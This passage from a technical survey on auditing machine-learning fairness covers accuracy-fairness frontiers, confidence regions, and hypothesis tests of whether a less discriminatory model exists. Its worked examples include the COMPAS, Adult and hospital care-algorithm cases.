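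Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, study accuracy and unfairness jointly. They measure unfairness as the share of a model's fit that comes from sensitive attributes such as race, sex and age, rather than as a gap between groups. In one approach, they resample the data, split it into training and validation parts, refit the model many times on resamples of the training part, and evaluate each refitted model on the validation part. The resulting points show how accuracy and unfairness vary together. In a Bayesian version, they draw 200 sets of coefficients that are plausible given the data and plot an ellipse around the resulting points. The ellipses tilt because the less fair draws are also more accurate.

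An auditor can't simply replace the rectangle with one of these ellipses. They reflect uncertainty about what the model's coefficients should be, but a finished model has fixed coefficients and only its measured position is uncertain. To estimate that uncertainty, the auditor has to keep the model fixed and resample the calibration cases. The resulting ellipse may have almost no tilt. Calculated from ProPublica's figures, the correlation between the errors in the COMPAS score's accuracy and in its equal opportunity disparity is about −0.06. In such a case, the rectangle is too cautious mostly because it adds two unfavourable errors together, and hardly at all because it ignores their correlation.

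### A flagged model and a flagged method

Panero and colleagues connect their two approaches to different questions. A regulator may ask whether a training procedure usually produces compliant models, which refitting on new samples helps answer. An analyst may ask whether one particular model complies. A flag applies to one trained model, so to draw a conclusion about the method, an auditor would need to know how it performs when retrained with other settings.

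The separately trained models on Jigsaw use the same penalty as the reference model, so the penalty can't explain why so many of them fell above the region. Taufiq and colleagues note that results on Jigsaw varied a lot between models at high accuracy, while the reference model's curve was smooth, so these models were probably flagged because their training was unstable.

The share of flagged models also depends on the settings the auditor tries. For reductions, Taufiq and colleagues spread the limits on disparity evenly between 0 and 1. If an ordinary model already has a disparity of 0.24, limits above 0.24 have no effect, so about three quarters of the models will be nearly the same, and one shortfall could be counted as 30 flags. The threshold optimizer has a similar problem because all its models are adjusted versions of one classifier and share its weaknesses.

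How the penalties were implemented may also matter. In the formulas Taufiq and colleagues print, the linear and log-sigmoid penalties lack the absolute value used in the penalty for the separately trained models. Without it, a large penalty weight rewards a model for reversing the disparity instead of removing it. If their code follows these formulas, some of the flags are evidence only against penalties without the absolute value.

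Comparisons of fairness methods also need care because the results can depend on tuning. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran a benchmark of seven fairness methods on tabular data while varying the batch size, learning rate and architecture. On the Adult dataset, the benchmark's best method lost its clear lead when the settings changed. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to train properly, while adversarial methods, which had been unremarkable, achieved good fairness scores. When Ganesh and colleagues compared only each method's best models, several methods were about equally good on almost every dataset.

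Image models are sensitive to similar choices. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested methods on seven image datasets, including CelebA, where the task was to recognise wavy hair. Most specialised fairness methods did not significantly outperform a carefully tuned ordinary model. The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model during training, and its learning rate affected both accuracy and disparity, while network depth and batch size had less effect on disparity. When an auditor flags a CelebA model, the cause may therefore be a badly chosen learning rate.

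Differences between underlying models can also distort a comparison of fairness methods. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on tabular data and devised a way to separate a fairness method's effect from that of its underlying model. They take a model trained for fairness and choose new cut-offs for each group that maximize accuracy, ignoring disparity. If the result is more accurate than an ordinary model, the method's advantage came at least partly from better predictions. They found that adjusting the group cut-offs of the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tested, at every level of equalized odds disparity.

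Among the methods that change training, a version of reductions was one of the two strongest in their comparison when paired with gradient-boosted trees, which are more flexible than logistic regression. Their data included a larger, more recent counterpart of Adult, the dataset on which 83% to 90% of the reductions models that Taufiq and colleagues audited were above the region. The studies also used different groups and software, so they don't contradict each other, but the flags on Adult are weak evidence against reductions as a method.

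A fairer test of a method would tune it first, pick its best models on separate data, and retrain them several times before measuring them on the calibration set. The auditor would also have to decide which models count as available. For example, the group cut-offs that did so well for Cruz and Hardt depend on each person's group at decision time, and a lender may not be allowed to use that information.

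## Adult income data: which frontier counts as achievable

Before testing a model, an auditor has to decide which other rules to compare it with. In the earlier class of four models, Q lies above the curve only because R does better on both accuracy and disparity. If a lender persuades the auditor to leave R out of the class, Q is on the curve and should not be flagged. If the auditor adds an imaginary rule that is always right and treats both groups alike, all four models lie above the curve.

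On the Adult data, Taufiq and colleagues found 83% to 90% of their reductions models above the confidence region. But on the same dataset, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, found that reductions came close to the best trade-off any rule could achieve.

### Frontiers with and without a model class

The trade-off curve τ∗(ψ) is a minimum over the models in a class. An unrestricted frontier is a minimum over every rule that turns the facts of a case into an answer, including rules that nobody knows how to find:

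τ_all(ψ) = minimum of disparity(h) over all rules h with acc(h) ≥ ψ

Finding this minimum exactly would require the full distribution, meaning how common each set of facts is in each group and how likely each outcome is given those facts. Every model in the class is also a rule, so

τ_all(ψ) ≤ τ∗(ψ)

The upper edge of a region is valid for both the class frontier and the unrestricted frontier. If a reference model shows that the curve for its class is at most 0.15 at some accuracy, the unrestricted frontier is at most 0.15 there too. A flag showing that a model falls short of its class's frontier therefore also shows that it falls short of the best possible rule. The reverse isn't true, because the rule that beats the model may lie outside the class.

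A trained model shows that a combination is achievable, while calculations from the distribution usually show which combinations are impossible. Such calculations can supply a lower edge without any allowance for the training gap. They can't justify a flag, because even if no rule can get below a line, there may be no rule that reaches it.

### The FACT frontiers

Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, avoid searching over models at all. They describe a classifier by eight numbers: the true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives in each of two groups. These numbers determine the accuracy and most common measures of disparity. To trace a frontier, they look for the eight numbers that minimise

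(error rate)² + λ × (sum of squared disparity terms)

for different values of λ. In the model-agnostic version, the only restriction is that the numbers are not negative and add up to the right totals, meaning the number of people in each group with each true outcome.

This restriction is very weak, because a perfect classifier satisfies it. A perfect classifier also satisfies equalized odds, so on any dataset the frontier for that measure is zero at every accuracy up to 100%. For demographic parity, the frontier depends on the data but is still far from achievable. Removing a perfect classifier's disparity of 0.12 in the Broward County figures would take about 296 deliberate mistakes among the 2,454 white defendants and would leave an accuracy of 95% across the two groups, compared with 65% for the COMPAS score.

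Kim and colleagues warn that this frontier should be read relative to the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any rule can achieve from the available facts. They estimate this error at about 0.12 for Adult, based on models that other researchers had tried, so an accuracy of 100% on the frontier corresponds to an actual accuracy of about 88%.

This correction isn't enough, however. In the simulated population described earlier, where a random 10% of outcomes are reversed, the best possible accuracy is 0.90. The model-agnostic frontier, shifted by the Bayes error, would allow that accuracy with no equal opportunity disparity. But only the cut-off at 0.5 achieves that accuracy, and its disparity is 0.946.

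The model-specific version starts from a trained classifier. Within each group, it allows any random mixture of four rules: follow the classifier, do the opposite, always answer 1, and always answer 0. This is much more realistic, but applying the mixture requires knowing each person's group, because the proportions can differ between groups.

Taufiq and colleagues compared both frontiers with their trained models on Adult, using 2,000 calibration cases and a logistic regression as the starting classifier. No method reached the model-specific frontier, and they called the model-agnostic one completely uninformative. They take this as a sign that models in the class may be unable to reach either frontier. Kim and colleagues adjusted Adult classifiers by mixing their predictions, and reported smaller disparities with little loss of accuracy. The two results are compatible if group-specific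 mixtures can reach the model-specific frontier but an ordinary logistic regression cannot.

Missing an unreachable frontier isn't evidence against a model, because good and poor models are both certain to miss it. The distance from the frontier can still help to rank models, since a shorter distance is better, but it doesn't show how much closer a model could get.

Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, reformulate the model-specific frontier as a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably. They also propose improving the trade-off by retraining only a network's last layer and adding a separate offset to the score for each group. They prove that this is better than existing methods and report experiments that support the proof. A model-specific frontier is a less demanding standard for a developer than a frontier for a whole class of models, because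 it concerns only what the developer could do with a network it already has. But the offsets, like a group-specific mixture, use group membership.

### What the facts of a case allow

The model-agnostic FACT frontier is flawed because it includes combinations of answers that no rule could produce from the available facts. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with facts unrelated to both group and outcome. Any rule based on such facts gives the answer 1 equally often to people who reoffend and people who don't, yet the FACT frontier includes a perfect classifier.

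To exclude impossible combinations of error rates, Wang and colleagues use a result that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s. Imagine a game in which two players each pick one of several bets about a person, and the payoff depends on the person's group and true outcome. One player sees all the facts of the case, X, and the other sees only the classifier's answer. Because the answer is computed from X, the second player can't do better on average than the first. Wang and colleagues prove that a set of error rates is achievable exactly when this holds for every possible game.

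In the simulated population, even the best predictions from X are right only 90% of the time, so no classifier based on X can be perfect.

There are infinitely many games, so the calculation adds them one at a time. It finds the most accurate set of error rates within a disparity limit, finds the game this set fails most badly, adds that game as a constraint and repeats. With no games included, the accuracy was close to 1 at every disparity limit, much like the model-agnostic FACT frontier. Wang and colleagues used up to 20 rounds in their experiments, with six bets in each game. Stopping early leaves the frontier too optimistic, since some impossible combinations of error rates may remain.

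They use the frontier to separate two sources of unfairness. Aleatoric discrimination is inherent in the data, and no choice of model can remove it. Epistemic discrimination comes from how the model was built, and they measure it as the model's distance from the frontier.

On Adult and COMPAS, the best methods came close to the calculated frontier. That frontier is an outer bound on the true one, and trained models provide an inner bound, so the true frontier had to lie in the narrow gap between them. Wang and colleagues conclude that developing new fairness methods would gain little on these datasets.

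This seems to contradict the flags for reductions on Adult. A model can't be both above the curve for its class and on the unrestricted frontier, because the unrestricted frontier is never higher than that curve. The two groups must therefore have tested models of different quality, or tested them differently. Wang and colleagues gave reductions a strong underlying classifier, then trained and tested on the entire dataset, as if the people in it were the whole population. This removes sampling error by design, so their result shows what reductions can do with unlimited data. Taufiq and colleagues tested their models on people who weren't in the training data.

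Because of the same design, the frontier has no confidence statement. It depends on an estimate of how likely each combination of group and outcome is given the facts. If that estimate understates how well the facts predict group and outcome, the calculated frontier can exclude trade-offs that are achievable.

### Soft labels and group cut-offs

Sharma and colleagues estimate an unrestricted frontier more directly. They start from soft labels, which give each person's probability of having a true outcome of 1 rather than the outcome itself. If disparity is ignored, the most accurate rule predicts 1 when this probability is at least 1/2. For someone with a probability of 0.7, the rule is wrong with probability 0.3. Averaging these error probabilities over everyone gives the Bayes error without training a classifier.

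With a limit on disparity, the best rule uses a different cut-off for each group. For demographic parity, the cut-offs are

1/2 + λ / (2 × group's share of the population)

for the group that gets the answer 1 more often, and the same expression with a minus sign for the other group. As before, λ is the weight on disparity.

Suppose the first group is a quarter of the population and λ is 0.1. Its cut-off rises to 0.70, and the other group's falls to about 0.43. Changing the answer for someone at the first group's cut-off lowers the expected number of correct answers by 0.40, compared with about 0.13 at the other group's. But the first group is a third of the size of the other, so the change reduces the disparity three times as much. Both cut-offs therefore give the same reduction in disparity for each unit of accuracy lost, and no other pair reduces the disparity more for the same total loss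 of accuracy. For equal opportunity, the cut-offs follow a similar formula, based on the share of the population that belongs to the group and has the outcome 1.

The group shares are estimates too, so Sharma and colleagues split the data in two. They calculate the cut-offs on one part and measure the resulting rule's error and disparity on the other. For a value of λ fixed in advance, they prove how many cases are enough. To get the error rate within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ, the second part needs at least

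(18 / ε²) × ln(6/δ)

cases. For a margin of 0.02 and 95% confidence, that is about 215,000, more than four times the size of Adult. Hoeffding's inequality would need only about 4,600 to measure one fixed model to the same precision. The formula gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one, so the method may do well with far fewer. The number of cases required in the first part rises with λ² and with how densely people's probabilities can cluster, because a small error in a cut-off changes more answers where many people are close to it.

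These proofs assume that the soft labels are exactly right, which is impossible to arrange for Adult because it records only one income per person. Sharma and colleagues therefore used probabilities from a logistic regression. If these match the observed frequencies within each group, the method estimates the best trade-off for rules that see only the logistic regression's score and the person's group. A better predictor might outperform this frontier, although it is meant to be unrestricted. If the probabilities are overconfident, the frontier may instead be out of reach for every rule.

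They compared their frontier with four other methods:

| Method | Approach |
|---|---|
| Exp-Grad | A version of reductions |
| OxonFair | Adjusts a trained model's cut-offs on separate validation data |
| Fairret | Adds a smooth penalty for disparity during training |
| MIFPO | Calculates a frontier from predicted probabilities, for demographic parity only |

Averaged over five runs on Adult, the frontier estimated by Sharma and colleagues was below the curves of Exp-Grad, OxonFair and Fairret for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. MIFPO's was usually even lower. Sharma and colleagues explain that MIFPO optimises a different quantity and isn't guaranteed to approach the best achievable trade-off. The comparison didn't include the single reference model of Taufiq and colleagues, so it doesn't show how far that model's upper edge lies above the estimated frontier.

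Lying below every trained model is also weak evidence for a frontier, because the model-agnostic FACT frontier would lie there too. Sharma and colleagues have better evidence from a simulated dataset. They could calculate its soft labels exactly, and their frontier was again below the trained methods' curves.

### The reference model must follow the same rules

Their frontier assumes that a decision-maker is allowed to use group membership. A lender that is not allowed to use it could have the best model the law permits and still fall short of the frontier. The table shows a hypothetical example with 100 people in each group.

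| Score | Probability that the true outcome is 1 | People in group 1 | People in group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 50 | 30 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Low | 0.1 | 30 | 50 |

A rule reaches the highest possible accuracy, 0.82, by predicting 1 for high scores and 0 for low ones. Its prediction for middle scores doesn't affect accuracy. If the rule can't use group membership, it has to treat middle scores the same in both groups, and the demographic parity disparity is 0.20 whether it predicts 1 or 0 for them. If it can use group membership, it can predict 1 for middle scores in group 0 only. Half of each group then gets a prediction of 1, so the disparity is zero with no loss of accuracy.

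An auditor who used the group-aware rule as a reference model would flag the best group-blind rule for a disparity of 0.20, even though no group-blind rule could reduce it without losing accuracy. The derivation of the upper edge fails here because the reference model isn't in the class of models that the lender may use. The same applies to any other real constraint on the lender, such as not knowing a fact until after the decision. The opposite mismatch does less harm. If the audited model may use group membership and the reference model doesn't, the upper edge is still valid, but the auditor will miss some poor models.

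The frontier of Wang and colleagues can apply when rules are banned from using group membership, because X can leave it out. Calculating the frontier requires group labels in the data, but using the rules it covers doesn't. Sharma and colleagues leave the group-blind case to future work, and expect to need more data if they have to predict people's groups.

Banning sex as an input may not stop a model from using it, because other inputs can reveal it. If an application form records whether someone is a husband or a wife, a flexible model can infer the person's sex and apply something close to separate cut-offs for men and women. The auditor has to decide whether the reference model may do this, and should apply the same rule to both models.

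### Better data instead of a better model

Even an unrestricted frontier depends on the available data. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of missing data by deleting values from the Adult dataset. They deleted each value in men's records with a probability of 10%, and each value in women's records with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70%, then filled the gaps with the most common value. As they deleted more of the women's data, both the frontier and the trade-off achieved by reductions got worse.

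A lender that keeps poor records about women could therefore have a model that is close to the frontier but has a large disparity that better records would reduce. An auditor who looked only at the distance from the frontier would find little to criticise.

Dehdashtian and colleagues draw two frontiers. The data-space frontier is the best trade-off for a classifier that learns from the given data. The label-space frontier is the best trade-off for a hypothetical classifier that knows each person's true outcome and group. Combinations of accuracy and fairness between the two frontiers are possible only with extra data, and those beyond the label-space frontier are impossible. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the label-space frontier is almost flat at 100% accuracy, for the same reason as the model-agnostic FACT frontier, so only the data-space frontier is a reasonable standard for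 a model on those measures.

In one experiment, models predicted whether celebrities in the CelebA photographs had high cheekbones, with groups defined by sex and age. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the two frontiers were about 20 percentage points apart in accuracy where a large disparity was allowed, and about 40 points apart where only a small one was. In FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by race, a few models trained on large outside image collections outperformed the data-space frontier.

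Dehdashtian and colleagues think the extra training data explains this. Another possible explanation is that their estimate of the frontier was too pessimistic, since their method isn't guaranteed to find the best trade-off. Either way, a frontier estimated from one dataset isn't necessarily the limit of what a model can achieve.

### Choosing what a model competes with

The main advantage of a class-limited frontier is that the auditor can point to an alternative. Every valid upper edge is backed by a reference model that someone trained and measured, so the auditor has a strong answer to a lender who says that nothing better was possible. An unrestricted frontier may depend on a rule that nobody could learn from a small lender's data. Wang and colleagues, for example, define their frontier as the best performance with unlimited data and computing power.

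The drawback of using a weak class is that weak models can pass the audit. A lender that insists on comparison only with logistic regressions can pass even if a more flexible model would be more accurate and have less disparity. The Adult audit has the same problem, because Taufiq and colleagues describe their class as neural networks but use a logistic regression as the reference model. The upper edge of the confidence region is valid for the larger class, so the audit's flags remain valid. But a model inside the region may be much worse than the best neural network.

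An unrestricted frontier doesn't depend on the lender's choice of model class, so it can support conclusions that a trained model can't. If even the best possible rule has a disparity of 0.15 at the accuracy a regulator requires, no lender can meet a limit of 0.10 at that accuracy. If a model is already close to a reliable unrestricted frontier, a different architecture would improve it little, and the lender should look for better data. On Adult, though, neither Wang and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues offer an estimate with a guarantee that would let an auditor draw such conclusions.

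For flagging, the best choice is usually the strongest reference model that satisfies the lender's real constraints, even if the lender prefers a different architecture. Real constraints include a legal ban on an input, but not a habit of using logistic regression. Some constraints are harder to classify, such as a lender's wish for a simple model so that it can explain its refusals. The auditor can then train reference models with and without the disputed constraint and compare their disparities at the same accuracy. In the example with three scores, the ban on using group membership accounts for the whole disparity of 0.20.

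## A hospital algorithm: testing one model without drawing the curve

An auditor can show that a model falls short by finding another model that obeys the same constraints and showing that it is better, without estimating the whole frontier. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a hypothesis test and applies it to a commercial algorithm that helps hospitals choose patients for extra care.

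### The algorithm and its data

The algorithm gives each patient a risk score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studies one hospital system that used it. There, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a care-management programme, which offers extra nursing and appointments to people with complex health needs. Doctors reviewed patients above the 55th percentile and decided whether to enrol them.

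The study covered 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the insurance claims behind them and the patients' later health records, so they could compare people with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to qualify.

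The cause was the outcome the algorithm predicts. It uses one year's claims, but not race, to predict the next year's medical costs, and does so about equally well for both groups. But black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they face more barriers to getting care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates how sick they are.

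To measure the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how large the disparity was, but it doesn't prove that a usable algorithm could do better, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a hospital doesn't know in advance.

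Their next experiment comes closer to that. They trained three new predictors on two thirds of the data, again without using race, and evaluated them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each predictor put in the top 3%.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
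| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The predictor of chronic conditions is clearly better than the predictor of total costs if the programme aims to reach the sickest patients, but worse if the programme aims to find the most expensive ones.

The measure of disparity matters just as much. Black patients account for about 12% of the data, so the predictor of total costs would select about 3.5% of black patients and 2.9% of white patients, while the predictor of chronic conditions would select 6.7% and 2.5%. The second predictor would therefore be much less fair by demographic parity, although it selects more black patients because they are sicker. A suitable measure for this programme must account for illness, for example by comparing selection rates among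 patients with at least five chronic conditions.

### The null hypothesis

Write h′ for the hospital's model, as before, and h for a possible alternative. The auditor chooses two margins in advance, m for accuracy and k for disparity. The null hypothesis is that no model h in the class satisfies both

acc(h) > acc(h′) + m

disparity(h) < disparity(h′) − k

Rejecting the null hypothesis means some available model beats the hospital's model in both respects by more than the margins. If both margins are zero, any improvement in both respects is enough. Larger margins make the claim stronger and harder to establish, and serve the same purpose as the tolerance for excess disparity described earlier.

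"Accuracy" can mean any objective the auditor fixes beforehand, such as profit or the share of chronic illness among the selected patients. The auditor can also require accuracy to improve for each group separately, so that a gain for one group can't offset a loss for the other. The class can exclude models that use race or that select more patients than the programme has places for.

Suppose the accuracy margin m is zero, and an alternative is exactly as accurate as the hospital's model but has half the disparity. An auditor testing at the 5% level will find it more accurate only about 5% of the time, however much data they have. To count such a model as an improvement, the auditor can make m slightly negative, which allows a loss of accuracy of, say, half a percentage point.

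### Split, search and test

The auditor divides the sample at random into two parts and uses the first to search for a better model. The search can take any form, such as trying thousands of models, different outcomes to predict or different penalties for disparity, but it must end with one candidate. The auditor then measures the candidate and the hospital's model on the second part.

An auditor can try thousands of models on the first part of the data without correcting the test on the second part for the number tried, just as when choosing a reference model's setting on separate data. If the null hypothesis is true, no model in the class is a sufficient improvement, so whichever candidate the search picks isn't one either.

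The auditor can test the two requirements separately. One test gives a p-value for the claim that the candidate's accuracy is higher by more than m, and the other gives a p-value for the claim that its disparity is lower by more than k. The larger of the two serves as the p-value for the split:

p = max( p for accuracy, p for disparity )

The two tests need no union bound. A candidate that isn't an improvement fails at least one requirement, and the test of that requirement wrongly passes it at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the other test too cannot raise that probability. The flagging rule for a confidence region, by contrast, relies on several bounds holding at once, so their chances of failure add up.

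### Why one split is not enough

With a single split, the result depends on luck, because another random division of the same patients gives a different candidate and a different p-value. An analyst could also cheat by trying 40 splits and reporting the most favourable. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of a false finding can then be far above 5%, as it can when an analyst tries 40 settings of a reference model. Readers who see only the reported split cannot tell that the analyst tried the others.

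Auerbach and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure over many splits and use the median p-value. Suppose five splits give 0.004, 0.011, 0.019, 0.060 and 0.210. The median is 0.019, although a critic of the vendor would prefer to report 0.004 and the vendor would prefer 0.210.

The median is not itself an ordinary p-value, but doubling it gives a valid one. Under the null hypothesis, each split has a chance of at most t of producing a p-value of t or less. The expected share of splits that do so is then also at most t. For the median to be t or less, that share has to be at least one half. A quantity that can't be negative and averages at most t can reach one half with probability at most 2t, which is Markov's inequality, so

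P( median p-value ≤ t ) ≤ 2t

Rejecting only when the median p-value is at most α/2, or 0.025 for a 5% test, keeps the chance of a false rejection below α. This holds even when the splits are not independent, which matters because they all reuse the same people. In the example with five splits, the median of 0.019 is low enough to reject.

Repetition also makes it much harder to get a favourable result by choosing the random seed. Suppose 30% of all possible splits of a dataset give a p-value below 0.025. An analyst who reports a single split will find a favourable one after three or four attempts on average. With 101 splits per analysis, at least 51 would have to be favourable. The chance of that is less than 1 in 50,000, so the analyst could try new seeds for a long time without changing the verdict. As the number of splits grows, the result comes to depend only on the data and the chosen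 procedure.

An auditor can still try several measures of disparity, margins or search methods and report the combination with the smallest median. Repeated splitting does not protect against this, so the auditor should fix these choices before seeing any results.

### The result for the hospital algorithm

Using data on 48,784 patients, Auerbach and colleagues rejected the null hypothesis and concluded that the hospital could have reduced the algorithm's disparity without making its predictions less accurate.

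The experiment by Obermeyer and colleagues illustrates how strong such evidence can be. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs raised the share of chronic illness in the selected group by 4.3 percentage points, from 10.5% (standard error 0.2 points) to 14.8% (standard error 0.3 points). Even if the two errors always pushed the difference in the same direction, its standard error would be only 0.5 points. The difference is more than eight times that size, which gives a p-value far below one in a million, so chance can't explain the improvement in finding sick patients. However, the experiment compared two experimental predictors, and the commercial score was trained on a different, national dataset.

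The original study had 49,618 patients, and their records are confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic dataset that imitates the statistical patterns of the real one. The improvability test included fewer patients than the original study, which suggests that it may have used the synthetic data. If so, its p-values account for sampling from the artificial population but not for errors in how the synthetic data imitate the real records.

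Independent evidence suggests that the algorithm could be improved. Its manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers kept the same training process and inputs but predicted an index that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is a large improvement on one measure of bias, but these figures don't show how accuracy changed.

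The test result also depends on the objective. In an additional analysis based on costs, Auerbach and colleagues could not reject the null hypothesis. This fits the earlier table, where the predictor of chronic conditions selected patients with 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the predictor of total costs. A hospital that defines accuracy as predicting expense may face a real trade-off. The auditor then has to consider whether it is reasonable for a care programme to predict expense, and cannot settle that by testing the model.

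### Comparing two models directly

Both this test and a confidence region need only one model certified as better to show that a model falls short. With a region, the auditor must estimate each model's position and show that the positions are far enough apart, whereas the test estimates only the difference between the two models.

That difference is often much easier to measure, because two models usually give most people the same answer. Those people are either right under both models or wrong under both, so they contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy, even though they add noise to each model's own accuracy. Count a person as 1 if only the alternative is right, −1 if only the audited model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average is the difference in accuracy, and its variance is

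( share of people with different answers − difference² ) / n

The earlier worked example had 1,000 people in each group. The audited model had an accuracy of 0.61 and a disparity of 0.22, and the alternative had an accuracy of 0.66 and a disparity of 0.10. Suppose the two models disagree about 15% of people in each group, and both favour the same group. The table shows how large each measured difference has to be, using normal approximations.

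| Method | Accuracy | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds for each model | 0.042 | 0.086 |
| Direct test, a separate sample for each model | 0.025 | 0.051 |
| Direct test, same people | 0.014 | 0.028 |

An alternative that was 0.02 more accurate and had 0.04 less disparity would pass the direct test on the same people but fail by a wide margin with separate bounds. The direct test is also stricter about false findings, limiting them to 5% rather than the 10% allowed by the separate bounds as used here.

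Part of the advantage comes from avoiding the full flagging rule's use of the worst case for both models at once. The rest comes from testing both models on the same people. That second part shrinks as the models disagree more often, and for accuracy it disappears when they disagree about 46% of people, as they would if their mistakes were unrelated.

These figures apply if the auditor chose the alternative using other data. If the auditor has only these 2,000 people, uses half of them for the search and applies the stricter 0.025 threshold for the median, the required differences rise to about 0.024 and 0.047 in a typical split. They are still little more than half of what the separate bounds require.

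The direct test gives less information in return. A region shows what the reference model can achieve at many levels of accuracy, so a regulator can use it to consider what limit on disparity would be workable, or to check another vendor's model. A rejection concerns one audited model and says nothing about the rest of the curve. (Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, keep the frontier and test whether a model lies on it.)

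An auditor who rejects a model based on many splits can conclude that a better model exists, but not which one, because each split may have produced a different candidate. To recommend a particular replacement, the auditor should train it, then compare it with the audited model on fresh data.

### When the test does not reject

A failure to reject, like a position inside a confidence region, may mean that the audited model is as good as any in the class, or only that the sample is too small. It may also mean that the search missed a better model. This last explanation is the hardest to rule out because the p-value only concerns the candidates that the search found, so more test data can't reveal a model that it missed.

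Auerbach and colleagues prove that their test is consistent, meaning that its probability of detecting a real improvement approaches 1 as the sample grows. This guarantee helps only if the search gets good enough to find the improvement. An auditor who searches among models that predict cost, for instance, may never try one that predicts illness.

Using the median p-value protects against lucky splits, but it also makes a reliable search more important. Suppose a better model exists, but the search finds it in only 40% of splits. In the other 60%, the auditor tests an inferior candidate and gets a large p-value. The median is then large too, so the test doesn't reject, even if the evidence from the successful splits is overwhelming. An auditor who sees p-values that are either tiny or large, with few in between, should improve the search before drawing any conclusion, and then test on new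 data.

The party doing the search may also prefer not to find anything. A vendor can repeat a weak search over hundreds of splits and report a high median p-value. The repetition makes the result look thorough, but it shows only that the same weak search keeps failing.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a partial remedy. They ask when a developer has searched long enough for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same purpose at least as well with less disparity. In their setting, the developer trains one model after another with the same randomised procedure, and each has to be accurate enough to use. The developer can reasonably stop when

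expected reduction in disparity from one more model ≤ cost of training it / value of a unit reduction

If training a model costs $100 and the developer values a one-percentage-point reduction in disparity at $50,000, the developer can stop searching when the next model is expected to lower disparity by no more than 0.002 percentage points. The developer doesn't know this expected reduction, so Hays and colleagues calculate an upper bound on it from the models trained so far. The bound holds with high probability even if the developer decides after each model whether to continue.

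Returns to this kind of search fall quickly. After t models from the same random procedure, the next one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of beating all the others is 1/(t + 1). In tests on credit and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that after about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. For several combinations of dataset and model type, fewer than ten models were enough.

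Their bound would make a failure to reject more informative, but only about the procedure that the developer repeated. A developer can widen the search by also randomizing the model type or settings. Someone who retrained the hospital's cost predictor only with new random seeds could soon show that further retraining was pointless. But the big improvement came from predicting a different outcome, which new seeds would not have revealed.

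Outside auditors may lack the data or computing power for a good search. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints (2025)* develops a way to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists even with these limits. It measures performance by cross-entropy and fairness by demographic parity, which means equal selection rates across groups. That is the wrong goal for a programme like the hospital's, so the method would need a different fairness measure there.

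The choice of null hypothesis determines who benefits from an inconclusive result. In the improvability test, the audited model passes unless the auditor proves that a better one exists. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms (2026)* reverses this default. It compares a model's errors, person by person, in predicting an outcome it is allowed to predict and one it is not. The model passes only if the data show that it predicts the permitted outcome better. A model that doesn't pass may be predicting the wrong thing, or the sample may be too small to tell. A regulator who worries that vendors will search half-heartedly for a better model could similarly shift the burden of proof, accepting a failure to reject only if the vendor shows that the search was capable of finding an improvement. One check is to run the same search on a model with a deliberately introduced flaw and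 see whether it finds a better one.

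## Loan and bail decisions: testing against the frontier when outcomes are missing

Courts also face the question of who must prove that a better model exists. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, an organisation can be liable for a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. The challenger first shows the disparity, and the organisation can then defend the practice as a business necessity. The challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, cite the 1991 employment statute, which makes even a job-related hiring practice unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact.

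That statute covers employment, while credit and housing have their own. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring such cases under the employment law.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a definition of such an algorithm can't be purely quantitative and has to rely on a standard of reasonableness. An auditor may be able to prove that a better model exists, but a court still has to decide whether it was reasonable to expect the organisation to find and use it.

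### A frontier in two error rates

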